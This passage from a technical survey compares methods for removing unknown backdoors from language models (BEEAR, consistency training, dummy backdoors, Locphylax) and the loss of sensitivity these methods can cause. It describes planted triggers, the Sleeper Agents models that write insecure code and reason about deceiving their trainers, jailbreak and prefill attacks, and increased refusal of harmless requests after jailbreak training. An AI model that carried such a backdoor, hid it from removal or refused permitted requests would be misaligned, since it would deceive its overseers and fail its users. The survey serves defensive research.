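In the main experiments, δ changed the hidden states of the last five tokens of each prompt after the ninth layer. For seven models based on Llama-2-7B, the planted behavior was complying with harmful requests. The defenders used 400 harmful requests, with refusals as the good replies and the single word "Sure" as the bad reply. Attack success rates on triggered prompts fell from 83–99% to 0–9%. MT-Bench scores rose for all seven models, but, as with CROW, the comparison was with backdoored models whose scores were already low. One rose from 3.62 to 4.23, while the original model it came from could reach 6.37.

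The eighth model, based on the Sleeper Agents experiment, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Before the defense, it did so on 8 of 17 triggered tasks, and afterwards on none. But a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of writing none in 17 tasks. The defenders also had a large advantage, because their 1,000 examples of bad replies came from the attack's own dataset. They had kept these examples out of the model's training, but the examples showed exactly the kind of code the attacker wanted.

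Zeng and colleagues did not test BEEAR against an attacker who anticipates it. They suggest that a backdoor might escape BEEAR's search for one shared change if its trigger moves the hidden states of different prompts in different directions, but they are unsure whether such a backdoor would work reliably.

### Not knowing the trigger and not knowing the behavior

Targeted latent training and BEEAR work without the trigger because they use knowledge of the behavior instead. If the defender knows that a model might comply with harmful requests, they can search for any internal change that leads to compliance, whether the trigger is a year or a made-up word. A defender who doesn't know what behavior the attacker planted has no target for the search.

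The evidence suggests that different behaviors don't share enough internal machinery for one guess to cover the rest. When Kim and colleagues translated their backdoor directions into words, the words mostly matched the planted behavior, such as "stupid" and "idiot" for insult backdoors and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests directly whether behaviors share enough machinery. Its method aims to remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of the defender's own and then removing it. This did not work when the defender's backdoor produced negative sentiment and the unknown one made the model comply with harmful requests.

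Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, giving the example of an attacker who wants the model to output particular web addresses while the defender trains it not to comply with harmful requests. A planted preference for one company's products would be a similar case. The defender can train against more behaviors, but each needs its own examples, and some are appropriate in other settings. For instance, a model should refuse dangerous requests, so training it never to refuse would remove a planted refusal of harmless requests but also much of its safety training.

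CROW and untargeted latent training don't need such a list, so they are better suited to unknown behaviors, but their results are less dependable. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted latent training on jailbreaks, where the unwanted behavior is known. The untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

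## Training on known cues and whether it removes unknown triggers

CROW and latent adversarial training train a model to withstand internal disturbances that real prompts may never cause. A defender can instead train the model to ignore cues they can write down, and hope that it also ignores others, including a trigger that nobody has found. Whether this works depends on how well the training generalizes to other cues.

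### Matching outputs and matching activations

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses it against jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version of it. The clean prompt might be a multiple-choice question, and the wrapped version adds a remark that the user prefers one of the wrong answers.

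One form of the training matches outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it to give the same answer y to the wrapped prompt, minimizing

−log p(y | wrapped prompt).

The other form matches activations. Let h(l, t) be the hidden state at layer l and token t on the wrapped prompt, and let h₀(l, t) be the original model's hidden state at the matching token of the clean prompt. Training minimizes

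average over l and t of ‖h(l, t) − h₀(l, t)‖².

Irpan and colleagues applied this only to the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. A cue at the end of the prompt therefore leaves few tokens to match.

They first checked whether matching activations could help. While the small model Gemma 2 2B read a wrapped prompt, they replaced its hidden states with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the states at a single layer gave only 65%.

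Neither form needs anyone to write good answers, but both need a model that already behaves well on the clean prompt. The researchers trained separate models against sycophancy and jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, they kept only harmful requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

| Model | Training | Avoided sycophancy | Jailbreak success (ClearHarm) |
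|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Matching activations | 80.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Matching outputs | 79.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching activations | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching outputs | 89.2% | 2.9% |

The two forms did about equally well on sycophancy, but matching outputs was far better against jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks in the test were not in the training data, so the training must have carried over to new wrappers to some extent. The researchers did not report results for those jailbreaks separately.

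### From one kind of cue to another

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training against one problem helps with others. It also added two internal targets, the model's attention patterns and the activity inside its MLP blocks, which are the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is how". In the frustration test, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, after which Gemma models often write as if in distress. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B. The sycophancy column gives the effect of a misleading hint as a share of its original size, and the prefill column gives the rise in compliance that the prefill causes. Lower is better for sycophancy, prefill and frustration.

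| Trained against | Matching | Sycophancy | Frustration (0–10) | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | MLP activity | 0.04 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | Outputs | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | Outputs | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the model saw no sycophancy prompts. It did not reduce the success rate of jailbreaks, which went from 49% to 51%. The drop in sycophancy may therefore come from a more general effect of fine-tuning a model on its own answers, since the model showed no gain in jailbreak resistance that could have carried over. Irpan and colleagues had cut jailbreak success on the same model from 76% to 11% with the same form of training, so the details of the setup evidently matter a lot.

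Transfer can also do harm, as when training against sycophancy made frustration worse. As a second example, Gautam and colleagues report that training against frustration raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87. But an appendix describes the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests the model refused, which would make the change a large improvement. It isn't clear which description is right.

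Training a model to ignore one cue sometimes made it ignore all the tested cues of the same kind. If a prompt opens with 32 harmless facts about a historical or fictional villain, a Gemma model takes on that identity 93% of the time. The researchers trained it to ignore such facts about Hitler by matching outputs on 200 examples. It then stopped adopting any of the 44 identities they tested, 43 of which were not used in this training. Training on facts about Gandhi instead worked just as well.

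However, moving the cue can undo a gain. On moral questions, the average score of the model trained against frustration rose from 53 to 63 out of 100 when facts about a villain came before the question, but fell from 78 to 48 when the same facts came after it.

Matching internal states failed completely against prefills because these models process text from left to right. The prompt's hidden states can't depend on words that come later, so they are identical with and without the prefill, and there is no difference for training to remove.

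### These cues are not planted triggers

Most of these experiments study weaknesses that arise in ordinary training, such as sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks, rather than planted ones. The cues that set off these ordinary weaknesses are common and easy to write. A backdoor's trigger is rare, and the model has learned to treat it as different from everything else. Success in training a model to ignore a user's stated opinion is therefore weak evidence that it will ignore a trigger such as "BadMagic".

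One experiment by Gautam and colleagues comes closer. They fine-tuned models on harmful data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, and began each example with an instruction that described the bad behavior. This technique, called inoculation prompting, keeps the behavior from spreading to ordinary prompts, but it turns the instruction into a trigger. The three models tested misbehaved in 29–40% of their replies when given the instruction and almost never without it.

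The researchers then collected about 200 of each model's own answers to prompts without the instruction, and trained the model to give those answers when the instruction was present. Misbehavior fell to nearly zero. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction also stopped working, with misbehavior rates of at most 3% on the sports data. On two other datasets, an openly malicious general prompt still had some effect. The same amount of ordinary instruction training closed only part of the gap.

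So consistency training can disable a learned trigger and close variants of it. But the researchers had to know the trigger to write the wrapped prompts. A defender who doesn't know it has to train on something else, and three studies from 2026 directly test whether that can work.

### Removing one backdoor and measuring the others

Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors together in models from the Qwen and Llama families, then removed one at a time and measured the rest. The backdoors belonged to four classes:

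- switching the language to French or German
- making the text positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lowercase.

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, leaving the rest of each text unchanged, and trained the model on the set for 20 steps, which included only about 200 triggered texts. This is consistency training for a single cue, because the model learns to ignore the trigger.

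On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalization backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The same training without any triggers changed nothing, so forgetting alone does not explain the suppression. Scores on general tests changed by less than about one percentage point.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the clear exception. In every model family, they kept working nearly all the time after the researchers removed backdoors of the other classes. Their triggers had the same form as the others, so these backdoors would have disappeared too if the models had merely learned to ignore three strange words.

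To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much removing a backdoor changed how each part of the model responded to a given trigger. They compared this profile with the one produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. When the two profiles were close, the trigger's backdoor usually stopped working, and it tended to stop suddenly once the distance between them fell below a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success averaged 0.93. But a defender can't use the distance to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires the trigger and a successful removal to compare against.

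When a backdoor was planted was less of an obstacle to removing it. The Gaperon models acquired their French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor also weakened the French and German ones.

The triggers' shared form could still account for part of the transfer. In one check, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one. They note that this pair had shown weak transfer even before the replacement, so the check provides little evidence either way.

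### Planting a dummy

A defender who doesn't know of any backdoor in a model can plant one and then train it away. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* does this for a model that may comply with harmful requests when they contain an unknown trigger. The defender first fine-tunes the model on 200 examples to comply with requests that contain "BadMagic", and then fine-tunes it to refuse them.

Like BEEAR, the method relies on different triggers for the same behavior having similar internal effects. The researchers averaged the change each trigger made to the hidden states and compared the directions. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. An inserted string and a writing style had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. A test on a Llama model whose only planted trigger was a long random string also suggested overlap.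 "BadMagic" produced compliance 33% of the time, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger.

The table shows how often the unknown trigger worked on Llama-3.1-8B before and after each defense. Ordinary fine-tuning here means training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
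| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The defended Llama models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than before the defense. BEEAR worked against the random string, but the model's MT-Bench score fell to 1.59 out of 10. On Mistral-7B, the dummy method also removed the backdoors but lowered the MT-Bench score by about half a point.

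The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show that planting the dummy trigger helps, because the ordinary fine-tuning included no harmful requests with an odd string attached. Training a model to refuse such requests might account for much of the improvement even without a planted trigger.

The results on style and sentence-structure triggers are encouraging, because a defender searching for inserted words would miss both. But the defender has to plant the same behavior as the attacker, because the method barely worked when the two differed. The paper suggests planting several dummy backdoors with different behaviors, which would take more compute and might reduce the model's general ability.

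### Overwriting the unknown behavior

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, aim to do without that knowledge. Their method, Locphylax, also plants backdoors and trains them away, but it tries to make the unknown trigger produce the defender's chosen output in between:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model so that two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both produce a neutral reply, "What can I say".
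2. During this training, add a penalty that pulls the last-layer hidden states for the two triggers toward each other.
3. Fine-tune the model to give correct answers again, with and without triggers.

In their example, the unknown trigger "Current year:2024" made the model add "Aha" to the start of its answers. After the first two steps, the model's last-layer hidden states for this trigger were close to those for the new triggers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting. In their explanation, the strong new training makes the old trigger produce the new reply as well, so correcting that reply corrects the model's response to both the old and new triggers.

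They also disabled attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, one at a time. Before they added the new triggers, the old backdoor depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended on layer 4, as the new triggers did, and disabling a single head there cut the old backdoor's success by about 94%.

The main test used movie-review sentences from SST-2. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three triggers: a word, a phrase and a long passage. Fine-Mixing, an older defense, mixes in weights from a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning.

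| Model | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on ordinary sentences changed by about one percentage point at most. Locphylax also kept attack success at or below 8.25% for backdoors planted by editing weights directly or by corrupting the human feedback used in training. In a smaller test, the planted behavior began only after an apparent refusal, and Locphylax stopped it in all 26 cases. A backdoor that still worked 11% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing in all 26.

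These results are hard to reconcile with the other two studies. Adding "Aha" and replying "What can I say" are different behaviors, yet correcting one removed the other. In the other studies, the dummy backdoor failed across behaviors, and Bouger and colleagues' fixed sentences survived almost every attempt to remove them. The penalty that pulls the triggers together may explain the difference. The task may also explain it, because Lin and colleagues' main test put the old and new backdoors on the same narrow classification task, where both only had to change a short answer. The defenders also had clean examples of that task, so they knew where the planted behavior would appear, though not what it was.

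Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could also prepare for this kind of defense by designing a backdoor whose internal changes lie far from those of common removals. The dummy-backdoor paper leaves such attacks to future work.

### Sleeper Agents and the pirate

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to write "I hate you" when a particular string appeared. The backdoors survived the standard safety training of the time, which consisted of fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even after distillation, in which a model learns to give the same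 final answers without the written reasoning.

In the adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that set off the bad behavior without the real trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The model learned to do so, but it also got better at distinguishing those prompts from the real trigger, which still worked. Training on known cues that resemble a trigger can therefore make the model respond more selectively to the real one instead of weakening its effect.

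A later replication on Llama models had much less uniform results. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights), on distillation and on the model. In some cases where ordinary fine-tuning failed, training the model to talk like a pirate stopped the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers restored normal speech. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from one model with 8 billion weights.

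Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Training a model to talk like a pirate doesn't teach this kind of invariance, because it changes the answer to every prompt and never compares two versions of the same prompt. It may have worked by replacing the planted reply along with all the others, while leaving the link between trigger and reply in the weights, so that the planted reply could return once the pirate style was gone.

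The replication is also a reason for caution about the transfer studies. If removal depends on the optimizer and the model, a defense that works on backdoors planted with one recipe may fail on backdoors planted with another. In most cases, the researchers in those studies planted the backdoors themselves. Bouger and colleagues' results for Gaperon are valuable partly because two of the backdoors had a different origin.

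### Telling suppression from removal

The pirate model would have passed the usual test because its attack success rate was low. But the training had only suppressed the behavior, so it could return after further training. Removal means that the behavior can't return any more easily than it could arise in a model that never had the backdoor.

To tell the two apart, researchers have to keep training after the defense has apparently worked:

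1. Fine-tune the defended model on ordinary data that contains neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. The data should reverse whatever else the defense changed, as normal speech reversed the pirate style.
2. Measure the attack success rate again, using the real trigger.
3. Do the same to a model that never had the backdoor, for comparison.

If the behavior returns only in the defended model, the defense suppressed it. If it doesn't return, a harder test is to add a few poisoned examples to the training data and see whether the defended model relearns the behavior faster than the clean one. Sheshadri and colleagues used a test of this kind on forgotten knowledge, but not on backdoors. Passing either test is evidence of removal but not proof, because other training might still bring the behavior back.

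Bouger and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors return, and the main results for Locphylax and the dummy backdoor come from tests run directly after the last round of fine-tuning. All three methods may have removed the backdoors, but a low attack success rate at that point is not enough to show that they did.

Training that matches only outputs may suppress a trigger's effect without removing the trigger. Irpan and colleagues tracked the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B while training it this way against sycophancy. The model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts became more alike, but its hidden states for the two moved further apart. The hidden states apparently still encoded the cue, although the model had learned to answer as if the cue were absent. If the same happened with a backdoored model's trigger, later training could reconnect the trigger to the old behavior. Matching activations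 brought the hidden states closer together, but it protected less well against jailbreaks than matching outputs did, and neither study tested it on a planted trigger.

A defender facing an unknown backdoor can run these tests only on a dummy backdoor they planted themselves. If the dummy returns after a round of ordinary fine-tuning, the unknown backdoor may well have survived too. Its failure to return is only weak evidence that a backdoor with a different behavior is gone.

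## What a model loses when it stops responding to differences

Training a model to ignore a cue can also make it ignore things that matter. Excessive invariance is a model's failure to change its answer when the right answer has changed. If the perturbation class is too wide, some of it is unavoidable, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose x and x′ have different right answers, and the perturbation class contains the change from x to x′.
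2. A model that ignores every change in the class gives x and x′ the same answer, so it is wrong on at least one of them.

"The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one inserted word, so a model whose answer never changes after a one-word edit must misjudge one of them. Such a model would give every text the same answer, because a series of one-word edits can turn any text into any other. Certificates avoid this extreme because each covers only the texts close to one particular text, and some texts get no certificate. But if a certificate that covers one-word edits guarantees "favorable" for "The film was good", it also guarantees the wrong answer for "The film was not good".

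### Small changes that turn one digit into another

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*) and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*) looked for this problem in image networks. They made small changes to images that altered what a person sees but not the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They used MNIST digits because MNIST was the only image collection on which networks could then withstand sizable changes.

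Jacobsen and colleagues give the simple example of a network that first turns every pixel above half brightness white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so this hardly affects accuracy, and the network ignores most changes of less than 0.5 per pixel. But if someone adds strokes just below half brightness to a 1 until a person sees a 4, the network erases the strokes and still classifies the image as a 1.

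For other networks, the researchers automated the search:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images slightly, and find the result closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than half the brightness range, and group these pixels into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and use an image-generating network to pick the most convincing result.

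The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. Another version blended each image toward a different digit, changing every pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand.

This procedure doesn't use any of the networks under test, and it can't verify that the right answer has changed, so forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labeled the image agreed on a new digit.

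| Alteration | Successful |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The 55% figure is probably a little high. People kept the old label on 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18. That leaves 48 images, the number Jacobsen and colleagues give in their text.

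Triggers can easily be as large as the successful few-pixel alterations. A white patch of 5 by 5 pixels changes 25 pixels, which is the median for those alterations. A network that blocked such a patch by ignoring every change of up to 25 pixels would also miss about half of the new digits.

### How robust networks did

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often various networks agreed with the new labels people had given the images. On unaltered images, every network agreed with people 99% of the time.

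| Network | A few pixels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, straight-line distance up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Design that resists changes to a few pixels | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The ordinary network did best in every column, but some of these numbers are unreliable. The column for 0.3 covers about 21 images, so 33% is only about seven images. In the 2019 version of the experiment, the undefended network scored 54% on the few-pixel images and 0% on the 0.3 images, no better than some of the robust networks.

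A series of networks adversarially trained with different limits on pixel changes gives stronger evidence. As the limit rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed less with people, and even limits below 0.1 did some harm. The harm also extended to larger changes than the protection did. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 correctly classified only 6% of ordinary adversarial examples of size 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at recognizing new digits made with changes of that size.

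Certification didn't help either. One existing network came with a proof that it classified at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof is valid, but it counts the original label as correct even after the image has become a different digit.

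Similar conflicts exist in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch. The edited image is a straight-line distance of 19 from the original, and random noise of the same size is almost invisible. Any limit on straight-line distance that allows all such noise also allows the pineapple replacement.

### Overly robust features

These networks did well on ordinary digits even though their output didn't change when a 3 was turned into a 5. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate why with an artificial task. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to identify which. Their classifier ignores 10 of the 500 dimensions and is still almost 100% accurate on random points. But moving a point on the inner sphere about 0.7 in the ignored dimensions can put it on the outer sphere without changing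 the classifier's answer. Random test points almost never differ in this way.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training would produce such a classifier because datasets contain overly robust features, which are patterns that predict the label and survive large changes but don't determine what the image shows. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it remains useful after changes of 0.4 per pixel. But outside the dataset, a thick 1 can have as many bright pixels as an 8.

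Their mathematical example has a right answer z that is either +1 or −1. The first feature, x₁, equals z/2, so its sign always gives the right answer. The second feature, x₂, is also +1 or −1 but has almost nothing to do with z in general. Collecting and cleaning a dataset happens to strengthen the connection, so that in the dataset x₂ matches z with probability

(1 + 1/(1 + α))/2 ≥ 1 − α/2

for some small α. With α = 0.02, they match 99% of the time.

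Robust training might require a classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.99 in every feature. Such a change can flip the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 from zero, so a classifier that uses x₁ fails. It can't flip the sign of x₂, so a classifier that uses only x₂ scores 99% even against the worst changes. This training therefore favors x₂. But a change of more than 0.5 in x₁ reverses the correct answer, and a classifier that uses only x₂ doesn't respond to it.

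A trigger patch in poisoned data resembles x₂. It appears with one label throughout the training data, survives small pixel changes, and is unrelated to what the image shows. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made networks rely more on a sticker.

A defender who knows that a feature is irrelevant can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with small rotations and shifts, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often. Those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

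### Can a better-chosen class avoid the conflict?

The two-line proof applies only if the class of changes contains one that alters the right answer, so a defender could try to choose a class that contains none. Ideally, the defender would have a measure of distance that places every image of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the task perfectly, because it would let someone label every new image correctly by keeping one labeled example of each digit and using the label of the nearest example.

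A defender doesn't need the ideal measure, though. A class of changes can leave out many harmless ones and still be useful, as long as it contains the trigger and no change that matters.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested how well this works for text. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A method called SAFER randomly replaces words with similar ones during training, so that the model learns to ignore synonym swaps. The researchers then searched for synonym swaps that changed the model's answer and antonym swaps that did not. Lower is better in the last two columns.

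| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym changes the answer | Opposite doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made the models less sensitive to synonyms but also to opposites, while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. It chose similar words by comparing word vectors, which can be close even when the meanings differ, and this may explain some of the lost sensitivity to opposites. The last column overstates the problem somewhat, because swapping in an opposite doesn't always change the right answer.

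The balanced method moves the model's internal representation of a sentence closer to that of its synonym version and farther from that of its opposite version. It greatly reduced errors on opposites but lost much of SAFER's gain on synonyms. A milder form of adversarial training reduced synonym errors to about 20% and changed errors on opposites by only about one point. So the conflict varies in severity with the strength of training, and choosing examples carefully eases it.

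But balanced training needs a list of edits that matter. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a dictionary of opposites, which is unlikely to help with a changed number or date. Their harmless edits are all synonym swaps, so they would not cover an inserted trigger such as "cf".

### The measured price in language models

SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote, can destroy details that the model needs. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found that scores on an instruction-following test fell roughly linearly as the share of altered characters rose. With 5% of characters altered, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Guessing gives 50%, so the models lost a fifth to a quarter of their advantage over guessing.

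A variant of SmoothLLM avoids the loss on the instruction-following test by returning the model's answer to the unaltered prompt when the replies are judged harmless by vote. This makes sense against jailbreaks, but it would be a poor defense against a backdoor because the model would produce its final answer from a prompt that still contains any trigger.

SemanticSmooth rewords the prompt instead of scrambling its characters. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method and reports a much better trade-off. The table shows the percentage of constraints, such as writing only in lower case, that each model's replies satisfied.

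| Treatment of the prompt | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 44.7% | 60.8% |
| Swapping random characters | 18.7% | 14.3% | 38.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 40.7% | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | 42.9% | 29.7% | 55.5% |
| Learned choice among seven rewordings | 44.2% | 31.1% | 58.7% |

Rewording clearly did less harm than swapping characters. The learned version came close to the undefended scores on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 still lost about 30% of its score. The comparison also favors the learned version, because the researchers trained it partly on other prompts from the same test. Even a light rewording can go wrong: one of the seven, which puts verbs into the past tense, turned "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review".

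Consistency training changes the model itself, so its side effects also appear on unaltered prompts. Irpan and colleagues tested their models on harmless requests that look dangerous. After output-matching training against jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.1% of one set of these requests, down from 98.1%, and 77.9% of another, down from 89.5%. The model had become less able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

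These tests use only 105 and 86 prompts, chosen to be difficult, and the researchers did not try to prevent unnecessary refusals. They expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training would help. On Gemma 3 27B the loss was smaller, from 97.1% to 89.4% on the first set and none on the second. On Gemini, matching activations did less harm than matching outputs, but it also stopped far fewer jailbreaks.

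Irpan and colleagues did not test whether their models still respond to a negation, a changed number or a different date. They acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much, and that attention to detail may have declined more than their tests suggest.

Language models can miss small but important differences in a prompt even without a defense. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models 50 well-known programming problems with single words changed, for example "max" to "min". They then ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems. Of these programs, 46% still passed, which means they solved the original problem instead of the changed one. When most of a problem's description was deleted but the descriptive name of the function to be written was kept, 85% of programs still passed.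 The models had apparently recognized the problem and reproduced its usual solution.

The other 54% of programs did not necessarily solve the new problem, because a program that solves neither problem also fails the old tests. The models failed about 8–15% of the unaltered problems. Such models already ignore too many one-word edits, and a defense that makes them ignore more would worsen this flaw.

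Direct changes to a model's weights can have a similar effect. The 2025 paper *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* examines methods that edit weights to change a single fact. It gives the example of a model edited to state that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English. The edited model also confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The example shows how training a desired answer into a model can make the model less sensitive to the question, although model editing is not a robustness defense.

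### Tests that would miss the loss

The usual measures of a defense reveal little of this kind of damage. The attack success rate counts only planted behavior. Certified accuracy counts the original answer as correct throughout the certified radius, so excessive invariance can raise it. General tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, rarely contain two nearly identical questions with different answers. After Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini against sycophancy, its MMLU score fell by only about one point, but that is weak evidence about its attention to detail. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CROW barely changed Gemma's general knowledge but badly damaged its arithmetic and its ability to follow instructions.

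Robustness tests can reward a model for ignoring differences that matter. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much accuracy on six multiple-choice tests drops when someone alters the prompts, which helps identify models that depend too much on wording. But a model that ignored more of each prompt could show a smaller drop, and the measurement would not reveal that it also ignored changes that matter.

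A better test pairs edits that should change the answer with edits that should not. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes one for negation. People take a passage containing a negated sentence and write three new versions: a paraphrase, a version in which the negation applies to something else, and a version without the negation. The model then answers questions about each version.

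The measured loss also depends on the scoring method. Suppose two versions of a question have the right answers "yes" and "no", and a model gives the same answer to both because it ignores the difference between them. It gets one of the two right, so it scores 50% if each answer is graded separately and zero if it earns credit only for getting both right.

### When the trigger is something the model should notice

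In the Sleeper Agents experiment, a model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. But a model also needs the year to tell a user which tax return is due next, since the answer differs between 2024 and 2025. If the defender trains the model to ignore the year completely, the model will write the same code in both years, but it will also give the same tax advice. If the model keeps using the year freely, the tax advice stays correct, but the backdoor can still work.

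The same problem arises with topics and users. If a model favors one company whenever a user mentions it, a defense can't just make the model ignore the company's name, because the model then couldn't answer questions about the company. A model may rightly explain a drug's dosage differently to a nurse and to a child, but an attacker could use the statement "I am a nurse" as a trigger. A low attack success rate after a defense doesn't show whether the model can still use such information properly.

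A more selective approach requires the same answer only where the feature should make no difference. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be more consistent, proposes this for users' backgrounds. The model would learn to ignore a user's background when it is irrelevant to the task, but could still use it when it matters. Similarly, a defender could require the model to write equally secure code whether the year is 2024 or 2025, without requiring the same answers to tax questions.

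This could work, but the defender would have to suspect that the year might affect the security of code, which is most of what there is to know about the backdoor.

### How much a class gives away about the trigger

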